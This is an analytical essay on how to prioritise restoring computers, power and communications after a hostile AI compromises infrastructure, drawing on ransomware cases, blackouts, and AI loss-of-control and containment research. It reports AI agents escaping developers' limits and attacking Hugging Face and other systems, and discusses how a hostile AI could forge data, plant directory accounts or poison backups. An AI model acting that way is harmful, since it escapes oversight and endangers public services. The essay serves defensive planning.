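# Which Computing to Restore First After a Hostile AI Has Compromised Infrastructure

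## Why recovery from a hostile AI needs an order of priority

After an attack that reached most of a society, someone would have to choose which computers to restore first. The machines that run power grids, hospitals, banks and telephone networks would all need checking before anyone could rely on them, and there would be too few people able to check them, and too few machines known to be good, to do everything at once. Hospitals face the same problem when they have too many patients to treat together, and they use triage to sort them by urgency. Deciding what to restore first is hardest when the attacker is a *hostile AI*, meaning an AI system that acts outside human control and against the people trying to stop it.

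No hostile AI has yet compromised infrastructure on this scale, and there appears to be no published plan for recovering if one did. AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) did slip their developers' limits several times in 2026, with much smaller effects. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, agents ran code on dozens of servers without interrupting the service, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists other incidents: a Gemini model got into three companies' systems, partly by guessing passwords, and an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, calls such events significant but says they have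 all been confined to cyberspace so far. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines, though other forecasters may well disagree. Because there has been no such recovery to study, any argument about what to restore first has to draw on cyberattacks, blackouts, exercises and the mathematics of scheduling, which provide weaker support than direct experience would.

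### Suspect machines and slow checks

If a hostile AI has spread through ordinary networks for weeks before anyone notices, a machine that works normally may still contain the AI's code, and the software that would usually report an infection runs on that same machine. Engineers therefore cannot identify infected machines by looking for symptoms. They have to examine each machine from outside with tools they already trust, or wipe it and reinstall from a clean copy, if they have one.

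A machine is *trusted* when people have checked it well enough to rely on it for a stated purpose, even if they haven't proven it clean. A hospital might trust a laptop to print drug charts once a technician has removed its network hardware, but not to send a payment. *Trusted resources* are the verified hardware, clean software copies and qualified checkers available for recovery.

A hypothetical example shows why the order matters. Suppose a city's essential services run on 40,000 computers, 2,000 of them in hospitals, and 50 qualified checkers can each clear four machines a day. Clearing them all takes 200 days in any order. The hospitals have everything back in ten days if they go first, but wait more than six months for checking to start if they go last. This assumes that a machine stays clean once it has passed, which nobody could take for granted while the attacker was still active.

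Responding to a hostile AI involves three stages. *Containment* means cutting the AI off from the computers, networks and power it needs to act. *Neutralisation* means removing it, including dormant copies, so that people can safely relax containment. *Restoration* means returning a function to service, possibly in reduced form. Containment itself does harm, since a government that shuts down a network to stop an AI also shuts it down for the ambulance service. Some functions will need restoring because the AI damaged them, and others because people switched them off on purpose and must decide when it is safe to switch them on again.

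### Why disasters and ransomware are imperfect guides

After a flood or an earthquake, equipment is broken, but nobody is trying to mislead the people who repair it. Disaster recovery planning relies on this. A National Academies publication lists damage and safety assessment among the recovery capabilities of the US Department of Homeland Security, alongside restoring transport, communications and utilities. Assessment is useful because inspectors can see damage such as a crack in a pylon.

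In November 2026 a defect in Microsoft's networking gateway servers knocked out email and Teams around the world. At the worst point more than 80 per cent of those servers had stopped responding, yet service was fully back after a little over 24 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026); Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages* puts the outage at roughly 36 hours. The Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control, had a separate failure on 13 November and steadied its network by blocking two sites after it noticed inconsistencies in the data. Officials found no sign of an attack in either case, so engineers could trust their instruments while looking for the fault. A hostile AI with access to those instruments could forge consistent data, and checking for inconsistencies would then prove very little.

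Ransomware is a closer comparison. Criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key, and they may still be inside the network when the victim starts to rebuild. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (2026), a review of ransomware recovery in manufacturing, recommends restoring a minimum acceptable function, even at degraded performance. It also recommends staged, monitored reconnection of *operational technology*, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and turbines. Both recommendations also apply to recovery from a hostile AI. There is much less evidence about reinfection. The review treats it as widely plausible during recovery, but public accounts of attacks on factories rarely describe it in enough detail to study.

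The comparison with ransomware fails because a ransomware victim can get outside help. A factory that criminals have locked out of its own files can phone a security firm, buy new laptops and download fresh software from the maker, because all of these are probably unaffected. The review mentions vendor unavailability among the things that may defeat a manual recovery procedure. If a hostile AI had also spread through the suppliers, software makers and security firms, vendors would normally be unavailable, and every victim would be calling the same few people able to check systems at once. Ransomware cases therefore give some idea of how one organisation rebuilds with help, but much less of how a whole society would rebuild without it.

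### The state of planning

Writing on loss of control has mostly dealt with the stages before recovery. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends measures for detection, escalation and containment, and finds that nobody has set clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix and three colleagues at Apollo Research, concentrates on factors outside the AI system, such as the setting in which people deploy it.

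Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, gives more attention to the aftermath. He adopts the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, under which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible, and plans a response only for the costly cases. For the impossible ones, he proposes preparing in advance so that regaining control becomes possible, though still costly. He then separates accidental loss of control, such as many AI systems interacting faster than people can follow, from adversarial loss of control, in which a hostile AI intentionally undermines human control. For accidents, he proposes automatic circuit breakers that people can quickly reset, like the halts that stop stock trading when prices fall too fast. For adversarial cases, he proposes a graduated series of deliberate steps, each of which authorities would keep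 in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

In his account, containment targets five things an AI needs to operate at global scale: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production and power. He lists them roughly in order of how much collateral damage shutting them down would cause. He sorts containment into three classes by the severity of the incident.

| Class | What the incident justifies | Steps against a hostile AI |
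|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, up to a single facility | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, countermeasure AI |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying computing power, international coordination |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production, at catastrophic cost, to prevent an existential outcome |

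Gruetzemacher argues that authorities should use a class of containment only when the incident's damage is of the same order as the damage the containment would cause. The conditions at the start of recovery therefore differ greatly by class. After Class 0, most infrastructure is still running, though he warns that an AI might have released destructive malware before anyone stopped it. After Class 2, a government has turned off the power, and he expects the disruption of medicine, food and water to affect billions of people.

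Gruetzemacher addresses what to restore first in a single sentence. Given sufficient preparation, he writes, recovery could focus on the things of greatest importance, including governance, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains. He does not rank the four or explain why he chose them over others. He leaves out electricity, although he calls power generation the most perilous kind of infrastructure to lose. This is probably because he assumes that a well-prepared country would have kept food and power going and could turn to the rest. On that reading, a country that had not prepared would need to restore food and power before anything on the list. The four also depend on one another. Gruetzemacher says that supply chains rely so heavily on digital infrastructure that an outage of days could cause a supply catastrophe, which suggests that at least some digital infrastructure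 has to be restored before them.

Two of his asides come closer to a sequence than the list does. In one, he supposes that power returns while networks and consumer devices stay disconnected, and thinks the AI might remain contained. In the other, he suggests that authorities who have cut the power but not the networks might disable the networks before restoring power. In both, electricity returns before connectivity, but his reason is to keep the AI contained, and he does not consider the harm that people suffer while they wait. He concedes that his treatment of recovery needs expansion.

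*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest thing to a rehearsal, a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency. RAND, an American research organisation, ran it four times over two months from spring 2025, with different players each time. Players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis. Of the fifty people in the attendance table, seventeen were current or former government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth run had a government background, while nine of the twelve players in the third were junior analysts.

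The scenario had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack of unknown origin hit autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power utilities, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Players argued over whether China, terrorists or an AI was responsible, because the best responses conflicted. In the second, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through digital systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories, and nobody knew their motives.

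The players wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug before the agents reached it, but they had none. They also wanted to know whether the government could shut down particular robots and control systems without shutting down all of them, but doubted it. Because they had no firm idea of what needed defending, they fell back on the critical infrastructure sectors that the Department of Homeland Security defines.

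The US list of critical infrastructure sectors is a poor guide to what to restore first, because it covers most of a modern economy, from energy and health care to commercial buildings, and does not rank the sectors. WaterISAC, the water industry's centre for sharing security information, reports that a 2024 presidential memorandum reaffirmed the list's sixteen sectors. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has begun a narrower list of "systemically important entities", which CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* describes as infrastructure prioritised by the national and cascading harm that its disruption could cause. This list takes consequences into account, but it does not show how many checkers and clean machines each entity would need before it could run again.

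Players in all four runs asked for backup systems for critical infrastructure such as finance, food and health care. In one run they pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks everyone meant to use to coordinate, and asked for trusted communications. They also wanted a detailed response plan before any such crisis. The exercise is decent evidence that experienced people, given two hours and no preparation, have no ready-made list of priorities to draw on. The second turn ends with the agents still spreading, and no run got as far as restoring anything, so the exercise is not evidence about restoration. A list of what to protect would not settle the order of restoration. A hospital belongs near the top of that list, but restoring its computers achieves little while the building has no electricity.

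### Four questions for triage

An order of restoration must be based on the answers to four questions. The first is which resources are scarce. Systems have to wait their turn only where trusted machines, clean software or checkers run short, and which of these is short may vary from place to place.

The order also depends on which functions need others to be running before they can start. Sometimes two functions each need the other first, which is a *dependency loop*. If a power company needs telephones to restart the grid and the telephone exchanges need the grid, someone has to break the loop by running the exchanges on batteries or using radios instead of telephones.

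The *harm rate* of a function is the damage done by each further day or week without it, and it can change over time. For example, a hospital may suffer little from losing grid power in the first days, while its generator runs, and much more once the fuel runs out.

The last question is how small each function can become. Its *minimal core* is the smallest version that still delivers the essential service and that the available checkers can audit. The rest may be able to run on *manual fallback*, with people using paper, voice and local controls instead of computers. If the imaginary city's hospitals could manage with 100 trusted machines instead of 2,000, the fifty checkers would finish checking them in half a day.

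## What is scarce: machines, people and clean software

Machines, checkers and clean software would run short for different reasons, and a country could replenish some of them much sooner than others.

### Machines

A machine that never had contact with the attacker, such as a laptop still sealed in its box, needs the least checking. Wiping a suspect machine and reinstalling its operating system costs less than buying a new one, but it can fail because malicious code is sometimes in the firmware. Firmware is the low-level software stored on a machine's own chips, and reinstalling the operating system doesn't replace it.

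Barracuda Networks, which makes boxes that filter a company's incoming email, gave up on repair in 2023. Attackers had exploited a flaw in the boxes before Barracuda knew of it, and Barracuda sent out patches on 20 and 21 May. On 6 June it urged customers to replace every affected box immediately, regardless of which patches it had, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2023-2868* (2023). The FBI reports in *Suspected PRC Cyber Actors Continue to Globally Exploit Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2023) that it independently verified that the exploited boxes remained at risk.

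The campaign was small: Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, found that the attackers had compromised only about 5 per cent of the boxes, SecurityWeek reported. Even so, TechTarget's *Barracuda Replace vulnerable ESG devices immediately* reported that two days after telling customers to replace their boxes, Barracuda had not explained how to do so. According to a later TechTarget report, Mandiant saw the attackers install a new backdoor on selected high-value targets soon after the replacement advice came out, and concluded that they had prepared for it. A hostile AI could probably do the same. Authorities planning a mass replacement would therefore do well to have the new machines ready before they announce it, although every day of silence leaves people using machines that the authorities know to be unsafe.

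Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, had to deal with far more machines at once. On 15 August 2012, malware called Shamoon overwrote files on its office computers and destroyed the part of the disk that a computer needs to start. Accounts of the recovery differ. In a statement quoted in The Register's *Hack on Saudi Aramco hit 30,000 workstations, oil firm admits* (2012), the company said it had cleaned about 30,000 affected workstations and returned them to service, and that staff had resumed normal business on 25 August, ten days after the attack. In CNNMoney's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015), Chris Kubecka, a security consultant Aramco hired afterwards, remembered 35,000 computers, 50,000 new hard drives and a recovery of five months. Aramco did not respond when CNNMoney asked it to confirm her account.

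Aramco and Kubecka may be describing different things. Ten days could be enough to get the main internal services running, and five months to build the newly secured network and larger security team that Kubecka describes. Aramco also had a reason to reassure its customers, while Kubecka was speaking three years after the event. The longer figure is safer for planning, because a machine can work again before it can be trusted. If all 35,000 computers came back over those five months, Aramco restored roughly 230 a day, about the rate of the fifty checkers in the imaginary city, and it had what Kubecka called a "massive army" of IT staff.

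The way Aramco got its drives would not work for a whole country. By Kubecka's account, the company flew representatives to factories in Southeast Asia, paid extra to jump the queue, and bought every drive on the production line. Floods in Thailand had already cut supplies, and she said that other buyers around the world paid slightly more until January 2013. Aramco recovered faster partly because everyone else waited, so if thousands of organisations tried this together, they would mostly bid up the price of the same drives. The 2012 attack also did not affect the factories, but a hostile AI might have reached the computers that run them, in which case even new drives would need checking.

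The American programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from small telephone and internet carriers gives a better idea of how long replacement takes across an industry. Congress created it in a 2019 law because it considered the equipment a threat to national security, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, reimburses the carriers. Their costs came to $4.98 billion, but Congress first provided only $1.9 billion. That let the FCC cover roughly 39.5 per cent of what it had approved, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026). The FCC borrowed the rest in March 2025, and most carriers then had until 8 May 2026 to finish.

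Most of them missed the deadline. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) shows that by mid-June carriers had certified the work complete for 53 of 126 applications, or 42 per cent. A week before the deadline, the FCC had given 26 companies up to six more months, and half of those companies blamed supply chains, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026).

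An emergency government could remove some of these delays. Seven of the 26 companies were waiting for permits, and one carrier had to relocate a migratory bird's nest from a pole. But the carriers also had advantages that a country recovering from a hostile AI would lack. They could identify the equipment to remove by its brand, their telephones worked, and their suppliers were open. We therefore can't use the programme to estimate how fast an emergency replacement would go, but it is good evidence that replacing equipment across an industry can take years even when nobody is trying to stop it.

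### People

A trusted checker needs both skill and a proven identity. CCDCOE's *Shamoon (2012)* attributes the Shamoon attack on Aramco to an insider with privileged access, while Kubecka said a technician had clicked a link in a scam email. In both versions the attack went through someone the company had given access. A hostile AI could hold stolen passwords and imitate a colleague's voice by phone, so checkers would probably have to prove their identity in person.

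Aramco's experience also shows how hard it is to assemble skilled people quickly. Kubecka's conference slides, *How to Implement IT Security after a Cyber Meltdown*, describe building a security team from nothing after the attack. She recommends recruiting through personal contacts, agencies and Reddit, and poaching from other employers, and warns that "good analysts are difficult to find". Poaching can help one company, but it doesn't increase the number of analysts in a country. She also advises managers to feed their analysts and let them rest, and that need for rest limits how far a government could make up for a shortage with longer shifts.

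Even fewer people can check operational technology. A specialist in office networks can recognise malicious code, but checking the controller of an electrical breaker also requires knowing what that breaker is supposed to do, and when. Without that knowledge, the specialist might mistake a legitimate safety setting for sabotage, or shut down a controller when nobody is ready to operate the equipment by hand. Much of this knowledge is specific to one site, so an expert from one power station would need time to learn the next. Aramco's recovery needed little of this expertise, because its oil production ran on isolated networks that the attack never reached. Its five months are a guide to how long offices take to restore, but a refinery's controls could take much longer.

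Training more checkers takes experienced people away from checking. Suppose that ten of the imaginary city's fifty checkers stop work for 60 days to train fifty newcomers, who will each clear two machines a day once trained, half the normal rate. During the training the city clears 160 machines a day instead of 200. Afterwards it clears 300 a day, and it finishes all 40,000 machines in about 161 days instead of 200. But until day 84 it has cleared fewer machines in total than it would have without the training. The shortfall peaks on day 60 at 2,400 machines, more than all the computers in the city's hospitals. Training therefore shortens the whole recovery but slows its first weeks, when the most urgent functions are waiting. A city could avoid much of that delay by training people before any attack, or by using trainers who aren't qualified to do the urgent checks.

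### AI models as extra checkers

AI could let a few checkers do much more, as long as they have a model that will do the work. Hugging Face learned this during the July 2026 break-in. The attacking agents left a log of more than 17,000 actions, and the company used its own AI agents to read it, reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that this took hours instead of the usual days.

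The team first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, which meant submitting the attackers' real commands. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. The disclosure does not name the models that refused, but Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, uses the company's later report to identify them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

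Defenders may be able to avoid such refusals by arranging access in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their most capable models for security work through restricted programmes, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. But a hospital or water company is unlikely to have applied before an attack, and a model on someone else's servers is useless once containment has cut the connection to them. The provider's own model may also be the attacker. When Hugging Face began its analysis, it did not know that the models attacking it were OpenAI's. OpenAI's staff began to see signs of the escape only on the weekend of 18 July, according to Forlini, days after the attack had ended. A defender who had rented an OpenAI model that week might have given the evidence to the same model that carried out the attack.

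Hugging Face advises defenders to vet a capable model before any incident and have it ready to run on their own machines. That seems right, but it requires powerful hardware, and a trusted machine used to analyze logs cannot also run a hospital's records. Someone also has to confirm that the model is clean. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models it hosts, but if they had, defenders elsewhere could have downloaded a corrupted model to help them recover. A copy saved offline before the attack avoids this risk.

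### Clean software

A backup helps only if someone made it before the attacker got in. Attackers had been exploiting the flaw in Barracuda's boxes since October 2022, according to TechTarget, and the company did not disclose it until 23 May 2023. Any copy of an affected box's software from those seven months might have contained a backdoor. A copy from September 2022 would have had no backdoor but would still have had the flaw. People restoring an old backup therefore have to fix its flaws before they connect the restored system to anything. If a hostile AI stayed hidden for four months and an organisation kept its backups for only three, the organisation would have no clean copy.

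Investigators also tend to revise their estimate of when an attack began. SC Media first placed the Hugging Face attack on the weekend of 11 July, but Hugging Face later reported that it began on Thursday 9 July. A backup from Friday 10 July would have looked safe at first and doubtful two weeks later.

Instead of relying on an old backup, operators can reinstall programs from the maker's originals and copy over only the recent records, such as patient files or account balances. This works well when the records are harmless, but records can also carry an attack. The agents first ran code inside Hugging Face through a malicious dataset that exploited weaknesses in the software processing it. Operators would therefore need to check the records too, or open them with programs too simple to run anything hidden in them.

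Unlike machines and people, software can be copied, so one verified copy can serve any number of identical computers. If 2,000 hospital laptops are all alike, staff have to verify the installation only once, but if 2,000 pump controllers each have their own settings, staff may have to verify 2,000 sets.

So the missing item may be something small. A blank machine needs recovery media, a disk or memory stick that can start it and install its software. The software may then need a licence, and some programs check theirs with the maker's server, which may be offline. Software that the maker supplies in a general form also needs configuration files to adapt it to the site, for example by recording which valve is at which address. The maker has no copy of these files. If the only good copy was on an engineer's laptop that the AI reached, someone would have to go round the plant and write the settings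 down again.

Passwords and digital keys need replacing as well, because clean software that accepts a stolen password is not secure. Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials and rebuilt its machines. The servers that distribute software also need checking. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a product that stores software packages and supplies them to other machines. There is no sign that they altered the packages, but an organisation that used such a server during recovery would depend on it to supply only clean copies.

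### The bottleneck rule

When a function needs machines, people and software in fixed proportions, the one that is scarcest relative to need limits the speed of restoration, and adding more of the others does not help. If *M* trusted machines, *P* working days of checkers' time and *S* software sets become available each day, and each site needs *m*, *p* and *s* of these, the number of sites restored per day is the smallest of *M/m*, *P/p* and *S/s*.

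Suppose a region is restoring its clinics. Each clinic needs ten machines, two days of a checker's time and one software set, made up of recovery media, licences and configuration files. Every day the region has 200 machines, 30 checker-days and six software sets available. It has enough machines for twenty clinics a day and enough checkers for fifteen, but it can restore only six because it has only six software sets.

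| Daily supply | Clinics the machines allow | Clinics the checkers allow | Clinics the software allows | Clinics restored per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 20 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice the machines | 40 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice the checkers | 20 | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice the software sets | 20 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Three times the software sets | 20 | 15 | 18 | 15 |

Doubling the machines or the checkers does not raise the rate. Doubling the software sets doubles it, but tripling them does not triple it, because the region then runs out of checkers. At six clinics a day, the region has 140 unused machines, which it could send to another function that needs few software sets.

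The Huawei and ZTE programme seems to have run into something similar once money stopped being the constraint. The share of carriers reporting trouble getting equipment rose from about 17 per cent in the FCC's December 2025 report to 35 per cent in June 2026, and the share short of labour rose from 9 to 15 per cent. Carriers had complained that data centre and subsidised broadband construction was taking the skilled workers they needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Telecommunications Providers Struggle to Meet May Rip-and-Replace Deadline* (2026). This is weak evidence for the rule, though, because complaints about the weather rose even faster, from 4 to 15 per cent, and funding can't explain that. Carriers with easy projects may have finished and stopped reporting, leaving the difficult projects in the figures.

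The rule is also less strict when one resource can substitute for another. A factory-sealed machine takes less time to check than a suspect one, and Hugging Face used computing power to do work that would otherwise have taken its staff days. A region short of checkers might therefore gain from extra machines if they replaced suspect computers that its checkers would otherwise have to examine.

A country can cheaply avoid a shortage of recovery media and configuration files by locking copies away and keeping them up to date. Specialists in industrial control systems are much harder to keep in reserve, so in a country that had stored its software well, their time would probably be the first thing to run short.

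## What depends on what, and where to start

Choosing an order of restoration requires knowing what each function depends on. Otherwise, inspectors can waste time checking computers for a function that can't start yet. For example, a bank whose laptops have all passed inspection still can't open while the server that checks passwords is down.

### Drawing functions as a graph

Planners can draw these dependencies as a graph, in which each function is a point and an arrow from one to another means the first must work before the second can. Suppose a town has an electricity grid, a waterworks, a hospital and a bakery. The waterworks and the bakery need electricity, and the hospital needs electricity and water. Arrows therefore run from the grid to the other three, and from the waterworks to the hospital.

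To find an order, planners pick any function whose incoming arrows all come from functions already running, restore it, and repeat. The grid has no incoming arrows, so it goes first. The waterworks must then come before the hospital, and the bakery can go anywhere after the grid, which leaves three possible orders. The choice among them depends on how much harm each delay does, which the graph doesn't show.

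This method gets stuck only if the graph contains a dependency loop. If it stops with some functions still waiting, each of them must have an arrow from another waiting function. Because the number of functions is finite, tracing these arrows backwards must eventually lead to a function already visited, which closes a loop. If every dependency must be met, no function in a loop can go first, so at least one has to start without its usual support.

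A system can often get the support it needs from more than one source. A hospital can get electricity from the grid or from its own generator, so the dependency graph has to distinguish between needing all of several things and needing any one of them. If the graph leaves out substitutes, it will show circular dependencies that a substitute would break. It also has to show how long each substitute lasts, because a loop broken by a generator will return when the fuel runs out.

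Some dependencies are also easier to see than others. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) sort dependencies into four kinds in *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies*.

| Kind | What links the two functions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | One uses the material output of the other | A power station burns coal that a railway delivers |
| Cyber | One needs information that the other transmits | A grid operator controls a distant substation over a data link |
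| Geographic | One local event can disrupt both | A flood reaches a cable and a pipe in the same tunnel |
| Logical | Some other link, often a human decision | Fuel prices change how many people drive |

In an attack by a hostile AI, shared software probably matters more, and location less, than in a flood. Two unconnected water companies at opposite ends of a country may use the same remote-access program. A single flaw in it could then disable both, and both would need the same clean copy of the program.

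A compromise also adds arrows to the dependency map that mean "must be trusted first". A map that shows only what has to be running would leave these arrows out, because a compromised server or tool may still run perfectly well. *Recovery and Aftermath*, a chapter by Perry, O'Connor and colleagues in a Google book on security, gives the example of an attacker who has compromised several laptops and the server that sets them up. The recovery team has to deal with the server first, because otherwise it would pass the attacker's settings to every rebuilt laptop. The chapter suggests installing a fresh operating system on the server inside an isolated network and configuring it by hand. Likewise, if the attacker has altered a tool that restores backups, the team must repair it before restoring any data.

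### The loop between electricity and communications

US policy has long treated energy and communications as the foundation of the other critical infrastructure sectors. Presidential Policy Directive 21, which Barack Obama issued in 2013, called these systems "uniquely critical" because they enable all the others. On a dependency graph, they would have the most arrows leading away from them.

But electricity and telecoms also depend on each other. Engineers restarting a grid have to balance generation against demand as they reconnect each district, so control rooms, power stations and field crews need to communicate. NESO, Britain's grid operator, says communications during restoration must support voice, data for operating and protecting the network, and information about its status. Telephone exchanges and mobile masts in turn need electricity, though they can run on batteries and generators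 for a while and need the grid only when those run out.

Whether the loop stops a recovery therefore depends partly on time. Suppose that a region's telephone exchanges have eight hours of battery power and its engineers need ten hours to restart the grid. The telephones fail with two hours of work still to do, and the work slows or stops. If the batteries last twelve hours, the engineers finish in time. A hostile AI could make the telephones much more likely to fail before the grid is restored, without tampering with the batteries, because engineers who have to check their control computers before using them will need far longer than ten hours.

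### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost their whole mainland grids at 12:33 Spanish time on 28 April 2025. The Spanish government's official inquiry report, *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis 28A*, found no evidence of a cyberattack, so engineers could trust their instruments. The blackout is still the best recent evidence on the loop because investigators recorded how quickly each side recovered.

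Spanish engineers began from several places at once. They drew power across the borders with France and Morocco and used hydroelectric plants that can start without outside electricity. Around each source they built an "island", a small working grid to which they gradually added power stations and customers, and they joined the islands together once they were stable. The first line from France was live eleven minutes after the collapse, according to ENTSO-E (2025), the association of European grid operators. By 14:46 every Spanish nuclear plant had outside power for its auxiliary systems, which include reactor cooling, and the first gas or other thermal unit joined the grid half an hour later. About half of Spanish demand was back late that evening; the inquiry gives two times, 22:30 and 23:32. By 07:00 the next morning 99.95 per cent was back, according to Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs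 the Spanish transmission grid.

Portugal's only neighbour is Spain, which had no power to send at first. Portugal's two self-starting plants got running after several failed attempts, and Spanish power arrived about six hours after the collapse. The table sets ENTSO-E's timeline beside the analysis of mobile coverage in *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (Kehoe, 2025), which used signal readings that phones collect in the background. Times are Spanish, an hour ahead of Portugal.

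| Time | Electricity in Portugal | Mobile service in Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| 12:33 | Grid collapses | Fewer than 0.1% of users have no service |
| About 14:30 | Still dead | More than 10% have none |
| About 16:30 | First self-starting plant running since 16:11 | More than 90% of the operator DIGI's users have none |
| 18:36 | First line from Spain live | Batteries and generators running down |
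| About 20:30 | Engineers extending the grid | Almost 70% of Vodafone's users have none |
| 00:22 | Transmission grid complete | Vodafone's service recovering since about 21:00 |
| About 01:00 | | Fewer than 5% of Vodafone's users have none |

Communications depend on electricity. INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula* reports that Portuguese 5G base stations have batteries that last two to eight hours, with diesel generators for critical ones. Kehoe saw Vodafone's coverage fall in steps as each group of batteries ran out. Demand made things worse, because people whose home internet had failed turned to their phones. The operators shut down 5G, which uses more power, and gave priority to calls and texts. Service then returned in the same order as the power, in Porto before Lisbon.

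Preparation made a large difference. At the worst point, about 16 per cent of users had no service at MEO, the operator with the largest battery reserves, compared with more than 90 per cent at DIGI. DIGI's users also waited much longer for service to return, many of them for over 24 hours, though the transmission grid was fully restored after twelve. Kehoe suspects that central equipment in Lisbon had failed, which would mean that DIGI needed more than the return of power to recover.

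Other services lost their communications too. Portugal's regulator found that emergency calls were severely restricted on fixed lines but still worked wherever at least one mobile network survived, according to Lusa's *Portugal* (2025). Spain's air traffic controllers had trouble with radar and radio links supplied by telecoms companies, so their employer, ENAIRE, limited traffic to keep flying safe.

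The evidence that restoring power depends on telecommunications is weaker. The Spanish inquiry lists telecommunications problems among the causes of delay. Control centres could not always reach their crews, and in some cases the national operator could not reach the distribution companies. Several of these companies also could not operate some substations remotely, even after power had returned to them, and had to send people to operate them by hand. That may have made the telephone problems worse, since manual switching takes more calls than remote switching, but the inquiry does not separate the two effects. Poor communications slowed this restart without preventing it, and we can't tell from this blackout whether a complete loss of communications would have.

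Spain had help that a country recovering from a hostile AI might not get. France and Morocco had working grids and were willing to connect them. After an AI attack, either side would have good reason to hesitate if the other's control systems might be compromised. A foreign power line is therefore a useful way to break the loop, but planners also need a way that works without it.

### Maersk and the missing directory

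In June 2017, destructive malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, lost almost all its computers at once. At Davos the following January, its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 personal computers and 2,500 applications in ten days.

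Greenberg (2018), in *The Untold Story of NotPetya*, published in Wired, describes the recovery from inside. As many as 400 Maersk staff and 200 people from the consultancy Deloitte worked from an office in Maidenhead, near London. They found backups of almost all Maersk's servers, between three and seven days old, but none of the domain controllers, the servers that hold the company's directory of users and computers and control access. Without the directory, the other servers could not check whether a user was a member of staff.

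Maersk had about 150 domain controllers that synchronized their data with one another. This protected the company if a few failed, but it had not planned for losing all of them at once. The team eventually found one working controller in Ghana, where a power cut had taken it offline before the malware arrived. The connection there was too slow to send several hundred gigabytes, and nobody in the Ghana office had a British visa, so one employee flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague, who carried it to London.

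Nearly every server at Maersk depended on the directory, so the company could do little with its other backups until that drive arrived. Greenberg reports that Maersk started reissuing computers to most of its staff about two weeks after the attack, and that some people in Maidenhead spent close to two months rebuilding the software. The ten-day figure is how long Maersk took to get much of its equipment back, and as with Saudi Aramco, finishing the work took longer.

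Maersk rebuilt thousands of computers a day, far more than the 200 that the imaginary city's fifty checkers could clear. But its staff could identify the malware, and nobody was trying to get back in while they worked. A hostile AI might have left itself an account in the directory months earlier, and the drive from Ghana would then have restored the AI's access along with everyone else's. Perry and colleagues advise resetting administrators' passwords first, then those of accounts that the attacker is known to have used and accounts with access to sensitive systems. That would help, but someone would also have to search the directory for accounts that belong to nobody.

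After a cyberattack, identity records and the servers that install software come before much of the computing in energy and communications, although neither is a sector on the US list. The directive's argument also doesn't mean that all of energy and communications should come first. Restarting a grid takes a few control rooms, power stations and voice links, while home broadband can wait.

### Facebook's lost tools

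Facebook, now Meta, broke its own repair system on 4 October 2021. Janardhan (2021), then its head of infrastructure, explains in *More details about the October 4 outage* that engineers doing routine maintenance issued a command that accidentally disconnected all its data centres from one another. A program meant to block such commands had a bug and let it through. The company's name servers, which tell other computers where to find Facebook, could no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew from the internet.

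Staff also lost many of the internal tools they needed to find and fix the fault, because those tools relied on the same name servers. Their separate emergency network was down too. The company had to send engineers to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down and the routers were hard to alter even with physical access. The outage lasted about six hours.

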